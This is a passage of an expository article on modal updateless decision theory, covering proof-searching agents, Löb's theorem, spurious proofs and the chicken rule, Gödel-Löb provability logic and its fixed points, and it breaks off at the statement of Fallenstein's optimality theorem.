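# Optimality theorems for modal updateless decision theory and the strength of proof they require

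## Background: agents that choose by searching for proofs

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is an idealised procedure for making decisions. An agent that follows it has a finite list of actions and a finite list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. It goes through the outcomes in order and takes the first action that it can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, leads to the outcome it is considering. No computer could run the procedure in full, because the agent has to know whether a proof of any length exists. The procedure is interesting because one can prove theorems about it.

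A small group of mathematicians and programmers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, worked out the optimality theorems for modal updateless decision theory in the first half of the 2010s. The main theorem covers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose that action. The agent gets the best available outcome on every such problem, provided its axioms are strong enough for that problem. No single choice of axioms is strong enough for all of them, and the guarantee fails for problems in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent.

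### What updateless decision theory asks

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X (all its memories and observations) and must return an output Y. S has to work out what follows if it returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S as a subroutine. Every part of the world that runs S on X will then receive Y, and so will any part that runs different code that always gives the same output as S.

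UDT and causal decision theory, the standard academic account, lead to different choices when an agent meets a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent holds the other program's move fixed while varying its own. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the causal agent defects whatever p is, and both copies get 1. A UDT agent varies the output of the algorithm that both copies run, so it chooses between 2 for both and 1 for both, and it cooperates.

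An "updateless" agent still takes into account possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, a coin lands heads or tails. On heads, someone asks the agent for its $100. On tails, a predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that sees heads and reasons only about the world it is in keeps its $100. Dai's algorithm still counts the tails branch, and if the predictor is reliable, an agent with a policy of paying ends up with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for one that refuses. The proof-searching agents modeled below make no observations and take a single action, so updatelessness plays no part in those models.

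Dai's algorithm uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to determine what follows from returning Y, but Dai did not specify how the subroutine works.

### A model with a halting oracle

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, filled the gap with formal proof, building on ideas that Slepnev shared with Vladimir Nesov. The world is a program U that returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent is a subprogram A inside U, and it has the source code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a utility u such that a fixed formal system proves

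A() = a → U() = u,

that is, "if I take action a, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

A search through all proofs might never end, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a statement and stops when it finds one will stop if and only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out what is provable. Soares and Fallenstein excuse this because the procedure is meant as a definition of choosing the best action, and nobody proposes to run it.

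They also point out that nobody has to tell the agent where in the world its copies are. If the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, a proof that cooperating yields 2 has to establish that the two programs are equivalent, and the agent only checks whether such a proof exists.

The problem comes from the logical conditional "P → Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false, and is therefore true whenever P is false. An agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so every statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome" is true of the actions it doesn't take, whatever the outcome. How much harm this does depends on what the agent can prove about itself, and working that out requires some facts about provability.

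### Provability inside arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of the basic rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction. Once we code formulas, proofs and runs of programs as numbers, arithmetic can describe them. "PA proves φ" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ, written □φ. With ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the formula ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent. Everything below assumes that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true of the natural numbers.

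By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. So PA proves that 0 is not 1, but it does not prove that "0 = 1" has no proof in PA.

Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA also proves φ. So PA can prove that φ's provability implies its truth only when it can prove φ itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look self-consistent. But PA can prove from the code that if "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is provable, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and the two programs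 cooperate.

This proof of Löb's theorem follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. It uses three properties of □: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ; PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ); and PA proves □φ → □□φ. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard device for self-reference, supplies a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. By the first two properties, PA proves □B → (□□B → □φ).
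3. By the third, PA proves □B → □□B, and hence □B → □φ.
4. Together with the supposition, this gives □B → φ.
5. But □B → φ is equivalent to B, so PA proves B, and therefore also □B.
6. From □B and step 4, PA proves φ.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥, because "not P" means the same as "if P, then a contradiction". The discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives an example: "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. The post accompanied an expository paper by Patrick LaVictoire on why MIRI's researchers kept citing Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. His short answer, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own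 output as part of the universe.

### Spurious proofs: the choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Suppose the world pays $5 if the agent takes the 5 and $10 if it takes the 10. The agent can read the world's code, so both "if I take the 5, I get 5" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" are easy to prove. But the agent might find a different proof first.

The LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10* states the problem informally: I maximise money, so if I were to choose the $5, it would have to be the larger sum; therefore I should choose it. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that a similar argument is a problem for UDT, and the argument can be formalised in arithmetic. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) does this for an agent that uses Slepnev's search with no further safeguard. The agent uses the first proof it finds for each action. It also knows that if there is any proof of "if I take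 the 10, I get 0", it will find that proof before a proof of any other payoff for the 10. The argument in PA then runs as follows.

1. The agent finds the honest proof that taking the 5 yields 5.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the 5.
3. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the 10, and so, the "if" being false, it is provable that taking the 10 yields 0.
4. The agent finds that proof first, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.

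So PA proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves outright that the agent takes the 5, and since PA is sound, the agent does take it.

Every statement in this derivation is true, including "if I take the 10, I get 0", which holds because the agent does not take the 10. A proof that works only because the agent provably does not perform the action in question is a *spurious proof*. The argument also depends on the agent's knowledge of its own search. Without that knowledge, the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" fails. As Benson-Tilsen notes, the reasoning has to fail somewhere, or it would also show that the agent takes the 10.

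Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a case in which the agent chooses badly because of how its proofs are supplied. The agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it validly shows some action to be best. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Let X be the statement that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. The supplier is a program that searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X is provable, the supplier finds a proof and the agent takes action 1. X is then true, because the agent gets 5 and the part about other actions holds vacuously. This argument can be formalized in PA, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore acts on a valid proof and gets 5 instead of 10.

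Slepnev adds that if the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one stays about the same length because it doesn't need to cover that branch of the code. An agent that prefers short proofs may then fall into the trap even if nobody planned it. Capping the length of the proofs doesn't help much, because the cap is an arbitrary constant that the description of the world doesn't determine.

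### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov fixed this by adding a step before the search, called "playing chicken with the universe". If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action a, the agent immediately takes a. A sound system can never prove "the agent does not take a" about such an agent, because the agent would then take a and make the statement false. The rule therefore never fires, but it guarantees that there is no proof of "the agent does not take a" from which a spurious proof could start.

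Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone (action 1) rather than both boxes (action 2). In the program U, the predictor runs A. The agent's action follows from two lemmas.

First, the formal system proves "action 1 yields 1,000,000" and "action 2 yields 1,000". Both follow from the code of U without examining the code of A. Second, the system proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields 42. Since it also proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000, and U returns only one number, it would prove that the agent does not take action 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take action 1, so the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, then, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes only one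 box. The same two steps give the right answer for the choice between 5 and 10 dollars and for the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of the agent.

PA cannot prove the second lemma about itself. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so any statement of the form "PA does not prove this" implies that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove such statements either. A reader who accepts the lemma must therefore also accept that PA is consistent. The difference between what is true of the agent and what the agent can prove determines which problems it solves.

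Benson-Tilsen lists objections to the rule. The agent seems to deliberately undermine its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code, and the rule does not extend neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. Still, Benson-Tilsen proves that for a simple class of agents that know their search order, the only orders that guarantee the best result are those that amount to playing chicken.

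Modal UDT has no separate chicken step, but it starts its search from the best outcome, and Soares and Fallenstein explain why this serves the same purpose. If PA proved that the agent does not take action a, it would also prove that taking a leads to any given outcome, including the best one. Since the agent considers the best outcome first, it would then take either a, which contradicts the soundness of PA, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome, in which case it loses nothing.

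That protection applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to find the best action available to a program that always plays Low, where High, Med and Low yield utilities of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never plays Med, so it also proves that if the program plays Med, it gets 3. If the procedure tries Med before High, it therefore recommends Med.

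### The logic GL

Arguments like these use very little of arithmetic. They combine statements with "and", "not" and "if", put □ in front of them, and apply Löb's theorem. Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, is the system that contains just this much. Its formulas consist of variables, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of the forms

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

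□(□A → A) → □A.

The second form is Löb's theorem, stated inside the logic. The logic has two rules: B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A. The axioms and rules prove □A → □□A but not □A → A, and adding the latter as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the second rule, then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and then ⊥.

GL leaves out nothing that PA can prove in this vocabulary. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. GL is also far easier to work with, because an algorithm can decide whether it proves a given formula, while no algorithm can do this for PA in general. The algorithm searches through finite trees, and the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Mihaly Barasz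 and Marcello Herreshoff, in related work, wrote software that computes what two programs do when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. According to *A primer on provability logic*, the software was efficient enough to check the examples in the paper on FairBot.

The other reason to use GL is that it can handle circular definitions. The agent's action depends on what is provable about the outcome, and the outcome depends on the action. Some circular definitions have no solution, such as "p if and only if not p", and some have more than one, such as "p if and only if p". Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if p occurs only inside □ in a formula A(p), then there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. B is called the *fixed point* of A(p), and algorithms can compute it. For example,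 the Gödel sentence ("I am not provable") is defined by p ↔ ¬□p, and the fixed point is ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA.

Fallenstein uses a choice between 10 and 5 as a first example in *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015). Let a stand for "the agent takes the first action" and u for "the agent gets 10". The agent gets 10 exactly if it takes the first action, so u ↔ a. It takes the first action exactly if it can prove that this leads to 10, so a ↔ □(a → u). Replacing u by a gives a ↔ □(a → a). The tautology a → a is provable, so a is true and the agent gets 10. The fixed point is unique, so there is no second, self-fulfilling solution in which this agent takes the 5.

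In this translation the agent's formula mentions the outcome only inside □, while the world's formula may mention the action directly. Fallenstein explains that a world can run the agent to determine its action, whereas an agent cannot run the world that contains it and has to reason about that world abstractly. The restriction on the agent also allows the fixed-point theorem to apply.

### Stronger axioms: PA+n

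If PA is too weak to prove what the agent needs, the natural remedy is to add the axioms that Gödel's theorem shows to be missing. PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. For n = 0 the axiom is ¬⊥, which adds nothing, so PA+0 is PA. PA+1 adds "PA is consistent", PA+2 adds "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. All these axioms are true if PA is sound.

Each theory in the sequence is strictly stronger than the one before. Suppose PA+n already proved the axiom of the next theory, ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥. Then PA would prove ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is equivalent to □(□ⁿ⊥) → □ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false for every n. Alan Turing studied such sequences in a thesis published in 1939 and extended them into the transfinite. *The logic of Turing progressions* (2016) notes that GL can express every finite stage of such a sequence.

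Barasz and colleagues give a small example of something PA+1 can prove but PA cannot. DefectBot is a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove "PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates", because that statement implies that PA is consistent. PA+1 does prove the statement.

It might seem that each new theory needs a provability symbol of its own. The deduction theorem of first-order logic makes this unnecessary. A proof in PA with the extra axiom φ is a proof in PA that uses φ as an assumption, and one can always move the assumption into the conclusion: PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. So "PA+φ proves ψ" becomes

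□(φ → ψ),

and "PA+1 proves ψ" becomes □(¬□⊥ → ψ). An agent that searches for proofs in PA+7 is still a formula of GL, and the same decision method still works out what it does.

The agent's choice can depend on the theory in which it searches for proofs. Suppose action 1 leads to the better of two outcomes if PA is consistent, and action 2 does if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice, but an agent that searches for proofs in PA cannot prove that action 1 leads to the better outcome. An agent that searches in PA+1 can prove this, and takes action 1. In 2011, Slepnev declined to call this kind of agent optimal in worlds where some actions have no provable payoff. The questions for a given decision problem are therefore whether such an agent will get the best outcome the problem allows, and which axioms it needs to do so.

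## Writing the problem and the agent as formulas

The theorems apply only to decision problems written in the language of GL. Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2017) rewrote the proof-searching agent in that language in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In the comments on that post, Benja Fallenstein proposed general definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem. The definitions below are slightly stricter versions of Fallenstein's.

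### Agents and universes

An agent takes exactly one of its actions, and exactly one outcome follows. A single formula can only distinguish two cases, so for more than two we need a list of formulas φ₁, …, φₖ of which GL proves that exactly one is true. Such a list is *provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive*, or p.m.e.e. for short. With three formulas this means that GL proves

(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ φ₃).

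The pair □⊥, ¬□⊥ is p.m.e.e., because it consists of a formula and its negation. The pair □p, □¬p is not p.m.e.e., because PA may prove neither p nor ¬p, and GL can't rule out that PA proves both. Ruling that out would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

A *modal agent* with m actions is a p.m.e.e. list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i". A *modal universe* with k outcomes is a p.m.e.e. list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₖ, where Uⱼ stands for "outcome j occurs" and outcome 1 is the best. If several outcomes are equally good, we join their formulas with "or" and count them as one outcome. For example, if O₂, O₅ and O₇ tie for first place, U₁ is O₂ ∨ O₅ ∨ O₇.

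Only the ranking of the outcomes enters the formulas, so a choice between $10 and $5 is written the same way as a choice between $10 million and $5. Problems that involve chance don't fit directly. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Abram Demski suggested that each outcome could stand for an expected value, but added that this becomes unrealistic in complicated situations, where nobody can compute the expected values exactly.

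The simplest modal agents are the constant ones. Constant agent i has ⊤ (a formula that is always true) in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. Another modal agent has two actions, with A₁ = ¬□⊥ and A₂ = □⊥, so it takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, this agent takes action 1, just as constant agent 1 does. But PA proves that constant agent 1 takes action 1, and it doesn't prove that this agent does.

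### Decision problems and decision theories

A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent. Formally, a *modal decision problem* is a provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive (p.m.e.e.) list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₖ(a), where a is short for the variables a₁, …, aₘ, one per action. Pⱼ(a) is the condition under which outcome j occurs.

Newcomb's problem shows how to get from a program to such a list. In Slepnev's version, the world runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the second box, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Action 1 is taking only the second box and action 2 is taking both. The second box is therefore full if a₁ holds, and the agent also collects the first box if a₁ does not hold. On paper there are four possible payoffs, from best to worst:

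- $1,001,000 requires a full second box and an agent that takes both, so P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬a₁.
- $1,000,000 requires a full second box and an agent that takes only that one, so P₂(a) = a₁ ∧ a₁, or simply a₁.
- $1,000 requires an empty second box and an agent that takes both, so P₃(a) = ¬a₁.
- $0 requires an empty second box and an agent that takes only that one, so P₄(a) = ¬a₁ ∧ a₁.

The first and last formulas are contradictions, since the two runs of the agent always agree.

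The definition requires P₁(a), …, Pₖ(a) to be p.m.e.e. whatever we put in the slot, even if it isn't a real agent. If outcome 1 follows action 1 and outcome 2 follows action 2, the list a₁, a₂ does not qualify, because nothing in the formulas prevents a₁ and a₂ from both being true. The list a₁, ¬a₁ does qualify, and it gives the same results for every real agent. It is safer to write the last outcome as "none of the others".

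Conversely, a decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe. A *modal decision theory* is a p.m.e.e. list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), one formula per action, where u is short for u₁, …, uₖ and each uⱼ occurs only inside □. Logicians call such formulas *fully modalized*.

The problem is under no such restriction, because a world can run its agent. If the agent were unrestricted too, some pairs of theory and problem would have no solution. Suppose the good outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes action 1, so that U₁ ↔ A₁. A theory that took action 1 exactly when the good outcome did not occur would give A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which no agent can satisfy. With □ in front of the outcome, this becomes A₁ ↔ ¬□A₁, which has exactly one solution.

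The framework grew out of work on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The "modal agent" of Barasz and colleagues is closer to a decision theory in the present sense, since its formula has slots for the opponent's moves. In their setting both players have to reason about each other through proofs, while here only the agent has to reason that way.

### One action and one outcome for every pair

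A theory refers to a universe, and a problem refers to an agent. If we put the two together, each depends on the other, and it isn't obvious that this circle determines anything. The fixed-point theorem shows that it does:

1. Substitute the problem into the theory, which gives the formulas Tᵢ(P(a)). Every uⱼ in the theory stood inside □, so every aᵢ now stands inside □ as well, even if it stood outside in the problem.
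2. The fixed-point theorem therefore applies. It provides closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ for which GL proves Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for every i. The basic theorem deals with a single formula, but we can solve for one variable at a time, substituting each solution into the remaining formulas.
3. Let Uⱼ be Pⱼ(A). These closed formulas describe the outcome.
4. If another list B₁, …, Bₘ also satisfies the equivalences in step 2, GL proves Aᵢ ↔ Bᵢ for every i. GL allows us to replace a formula by one that is provably equivalent, even inside □, so it also proves Pⱼ(A) ↔ Pⱼ(B).

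Exactly one of A₁, …, Aₘ is true because the theory is p.m.e.e., and exactly one of U₁, …, Uₖ is true because the problem is. So every modal decision theory takes one action on every modal decision problem and gets one outcome. The formulas A₁, …, Aₘ no longer refer to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the fixed-point theorem as showing that self-reference is not really necessary.

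cousin_it gives some small examples. Suppose the agent takes an action a exactly if it can prove that this leads to a good outcome o, so that a ↔ □(a → o). If o is true regardless, the fixed point is ⊤, and the agent takes the action. If o is false regardless, the equivalence becomes a ↔ □¬a. The fixed point is then □⊥, which is false, so the agent does not take the action, though taking it wouldn't have helped anyway. If o occurs exactly when the agent does *not* take the action, so that o ↔ ¬a, the fixed point is again □⊥. The agent refrains, and this time refraining produces the good outcome.

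A second uniqueness result, which Barasz and colleagues derive from the first, connects these results about formulas to the agents of the previous section, which were programs with a halting oracle. If two sentences of arithmetic provably satisfy the same equivalence of this kind, PA proves that they are equivalent to each other. From the code of a program that implements the theory, PA can prove that the sentences "the program takes action i" satisfy the equivalences in step 2. PA therefore proves that the program takes action i if and only if Aᵢ. The action doesn't depend on the choice of programming language or of a way to code proofs as numbers.

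### Modal UDT as a loop and as a formula

Modal UDT is easiest to read as a program with a halting oracle:

```
for each outcome j = 1, ..., k:        (best to worst)
    for each action i = 1, ..., m:
        if PA proves "if I take action i, then outcome j occurs":
            take action i and stop
take action 1
```

If several actions provably lead to the same outcome, the agent takes the one with the lowest number. In the last line, action 1 is the default when the agent can't prove anything about any action. This choice is a convention, and any other action could be the default instead.

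At each step the agent only checks whether a proof exists, so the order in which it would find individual proofs doesn't matter. The problem Benson-Tilsen described, in which the agent finds a spurious proof before the genuine one for the same action, therefore can't arise in that form.

To turn the loop into a modal decision theory, we need a formula for each action that is true exactly when the loop returns that action. Write UDTᵢ(u) for this formula, and write S(j,i) for the test in the third line of the program:

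S(j,i) = □(UDTᵢ(u) → uⱼ).

The loop tries the pairs (j,i) in a fixed order: (1,1), (1,2), …, (1,m), then (2,1), and so on. One pair is smaller than another if the loop tries it earlier. For every action i except the default action, the formula is

UDTᵢ(u) ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ S(j,i) ∧ ⋀ ¬S(j′,i′) ],

where ⋁ⱼ means "for at least one outcome j", and ⋀ covers all pairs (j′,i′) smaller than (j,i). The first clause, S(j,i), means that PA proves that action i leads to outcome j. The second means that every earlier test failed: no action provably leads to a better outcome, and no action with a lower number provably leads to outcome j. Together they state that the loop stops at (j,i).

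Action 1 needs one more clause:

UDT₁(u) ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ S(j,1) ∧ ⋀ ¬S(j′,i′) ] ∨ ⋀ ¬S(j″,i″),

where the last ⋀ covers all pairs (j″,i″). The agent takes action 1 either because the loop stops there or because every test fails.

The formulas UDTᵢ(u) occur on both sides of these definitions, since the agent reasons about its own action. On the right they occur only inside S, and hence inside □, so the fixed-point theorem lets us replace them with formulas in which only u₁, …, uₖ occur. The theorem as Barasz and colleagues state it also guarantees that any variable that occurs only inside □ before the replacement still does afterwards. The result is therefore fully modalized, as the definition of a decision theory requires. It is also p.m.e.e., because exactly one of the formulas is true. If every test fails, it is the formula for action 1; otherwise, it is the formula for the action in the first pair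 that passes.

With two actions and two outcomes, the formulas are short enough to write out. On a given problem, the agent's action satisfies

A₁ ↔ S(1,1) ∨ [¬S(1,1) ∧ ¬S(1,2) ∧ S(2,1)] ∨ [all four tests fail]

A₂ ↔ [¬S(1,1) ∧ S(1,2)] ∨ [¬S(1,1) ∧ ¬S(1,2) ∧ ¬S(2,1) ∧ S(2,2)].

The version by cousin_it first collects every provable action-outcome pair, then picks the action whose outcome ranks highest. For two actions and two outcomes, this gives the same formulas, except that the default is the second action.

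To make the agent search for proofs in a stronger theory, we change only the tests S(j,i). For PA+n, S(j,i) becomes □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → (UDTᵢ(u) → uⱼ)). Modal UDT is therefore a family of decision theories, one for each choice of axioms.

### Problems that reward actions alone

The optimality theorem covers problems in which two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, however they arrived at the action. Take two lists of variables, a and b, and write a ↔ b for "aᵢ ↔ bᵢ for every i". A modal decision problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

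(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

If no action variable in P₁(a), …, Pₖ(a) occurs inside □, as in most cases, the problem is provably extensional. The extensionality condition is then a propositional tautology, because if a and b agree on every variable, any formula that combines those variables with "and", "or" and "not" has the same truth value for both. Newcomb's problem as encoded above is provably extensional for this reason. A problem may still contain □ around formulas without action variables, for instance if its payout depends on whether PA is consistent.

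A problem that fails the test can still be provably extensional. For example, the formula □(a₁ ∨ ¬a₁) is true whatever a₁ is. Passing the test also doesn't make a problem easy for the agent, since agent-punishing problems pass it too. These problems give the best outcome to any action except the one a chosen decision theory takes.

GL lets us replace one formula by another, even inside □, if GL has proved them equivalent. The definition of extensionality only assumes that a ↔ b is true, and two formulas can have the same truth value without PA being able to prove it. So we can't use this rule to show that every problem is provably extensional.

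Fallenstein's counterexample uses the formulas ⊤ and ¬□⊥. Suppose an agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action 1, and the bad outcome otherwise, so that P₁(a) = □a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬□a₁. Constant agent 1 has A₁ = ⊤. PA proves ⊤, so this agent gets the good outcome. The agent with A₁ = ¬□⊥ also takes action 1, but PA does not prove ¬□⊥, so this agent gets the bad outcome. If the problem were provably extensional, GL would prove

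(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥),

which simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". That statement is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and GL does not prove false statements. In a problem like this one the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent, and the optimality theorem does not apply to it.

### Every such problem is a table

A provably extensional problem can be long and contain many nested boxes, but for any real agent it reduces to a table with one row per action and one column per outcome. Write cᵢ for constant agent i. The entry in row i and column j is the closed formula Pⱼ(cᵢ), which states that constant agent i gets outcome j. For any modal agent A that faces the problem, GL proves

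Uⱼ ↔ (A₁ ∧ Pⱼ(c₁)) ∨ … ∨ (Aₘ ∧ Pⱼ(cₘ)).

In words, outcome j occurs exactly if the agent takes some action i for which the entry in row i and column j is true. The proof is short:

1. GL proves that exactly one of A₁, …, Aₘ is true. So if Aᵢ is true, A agrees with constant agent i in every place. In symbols, GL proves Aᵢ → (A ↔ cᵢ).
2. Extensionality, applied to A and cᵢ, then gives Aᵢ → (Pⱼ(A) ↔ Pⱼ(cᵢ)).
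3. Uⱼ is Pⱼ(A), and the agent takes one of its m actions, so combining these statements for all i gives the equivalence.

Step 1 works inside GL for any agent, including one whose action PA cannot determine, because the proof uses only the fact that one of the rows applies.

As an example, take the problem from the end of the previous section, in which action 1 leads to the better outcome if PA is consistent and action 2 does if it is not. Its first formula is P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ □⊥), and P₂(a) is the negation of P₁(a). Putting ⊤ and then ⊥ in place of a₁ gives this table:

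| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ¬□⊥ | □⊥ |
| Action 2 | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ |

Since P₁(a), …, Pₖ(a) is p.m.e.e., each row contains exactly one true formula. The true entries make up the *true action-outcome map*, which assigns to each action i the outcome f(i) that every agent that takes i gets. In this example, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2. The best outcome any agent can get is the best one in the map. But PA cannot prove any of the true entries.

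### A complete example

This version of the choice between 5 and 10 dollars lists the 5 first. Fallenstein's example in the previous section listed the better action first, and the order affects what PA can prove.

**The problem.** Action 1 is taking the 5 and action 2 is taking the 10. Outcome 1 is getting $10 and outcome 2 is getting $5. The agent gets $10 exactly if it takes the 10, so

P₁(a) = a₂ and P₂(a) = ¬a₂.

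The list consists of a formula and its negation, so it is p.m.e.e. whatever we put in the slot. The list contains no □, so the problem is provably extensional. In the table, the row for action 1 is ⊥, ⊤ and the row for action 2 is ⊤, ⊥. PA proves all the true entries.

Modal UDT first checks whether PA proves that taking the 5 leads to $10, which is the formula S(1,1) = □(A₁ → U₁). Since U₁ is equivalent to A₂, the formula inside the box is equivalent to A₁ → A₂. Exactly one of A₁ and A₂ is true, so this holds exactly when A₂ does, and the test becomes □A₂. The agent therefore takes the 5 if PA proves that it takes the 10.

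If the first test fails, the agent asks whether PA proves that taking the 10 leads to $10. This is □(A₂ → A₂), which is true, so the loop never gets beyond this point. The formulas for the two actions reduce to

A₁ ↔ □A₂ and A₂ ↔ ¬□A₂.

**The fixed point.** The second equivalence defines the Gödel sentence, so its solution is again A₂ = ¬□⊥. To check this, we show that GL proves ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated inside the logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The right-to-left direction holds because PA is consistent if there is a sentence it does not prove. It follows that A₁ = □⊥.

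PA is consistent, so A₂ is true. The agent takes the 10 and gets the best outcome. PA cannot prove that the agent takes the 10, because a proof would make the first test succeed and the agent would take the 5.

If we list the 10 first, the first test is □(A₁ → A₁), and the solution is A₁ = ⊤. The agent again takes the 10, but now PA proves that it does. PA therefore also proves that the agent does not take the 5, and hence that "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $10". This proof is spurious but harmless, since the agent has already found a way to get the $10. Fallenstein, who noticed this in the discussion under cousin_it's post, concluded that an agent of this kind either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

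Newcomb's problem, with its four payoffs, shows what happens when nobody can get the top outcome. The first two tests concern $1,001,000, whose formula is a contradiction, so they reduce to □¬A₁ and □¬A₂. They ask whether PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and whether it proves that the agent does not take action 2. If either test succeeds, the agent takes the action in question, which is exactly the chicken rule. The third test, whether taking only the second box leads to $1,000,000, is □(A₁ → A₁), and it succeeds. So the agent takes both boxes only if the second test succeeds and the first fails:

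A₂ ↔ ¬□¬A₁ ∧ □¬A₂.

If A₂ were true, PA would prove ¬A₂, and since PA is sound, A₂ would be false. So A₂ is false, and the agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. PA cannot prove that the agent does this, just as it cannot prove what the agent does in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. If it could, □¬A₂ would be true and □¬A₁ false, and the agent would take both boxes. If the encoding leaves out the two impossible payoffs, then A₁ = ⊤ instead. The agent takes the same action, and PA can prove it.

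## The optimality theorem and its proof

In a provably extensional problem, the true action-outcome map determines the best outcome that any agent can get. Whether modal UDT gets that outcome depends on what it can prove about the problem. In January 2015, Benja Fallenstein proved that there are always axioms that let it prove enough to get it.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get on that problem.

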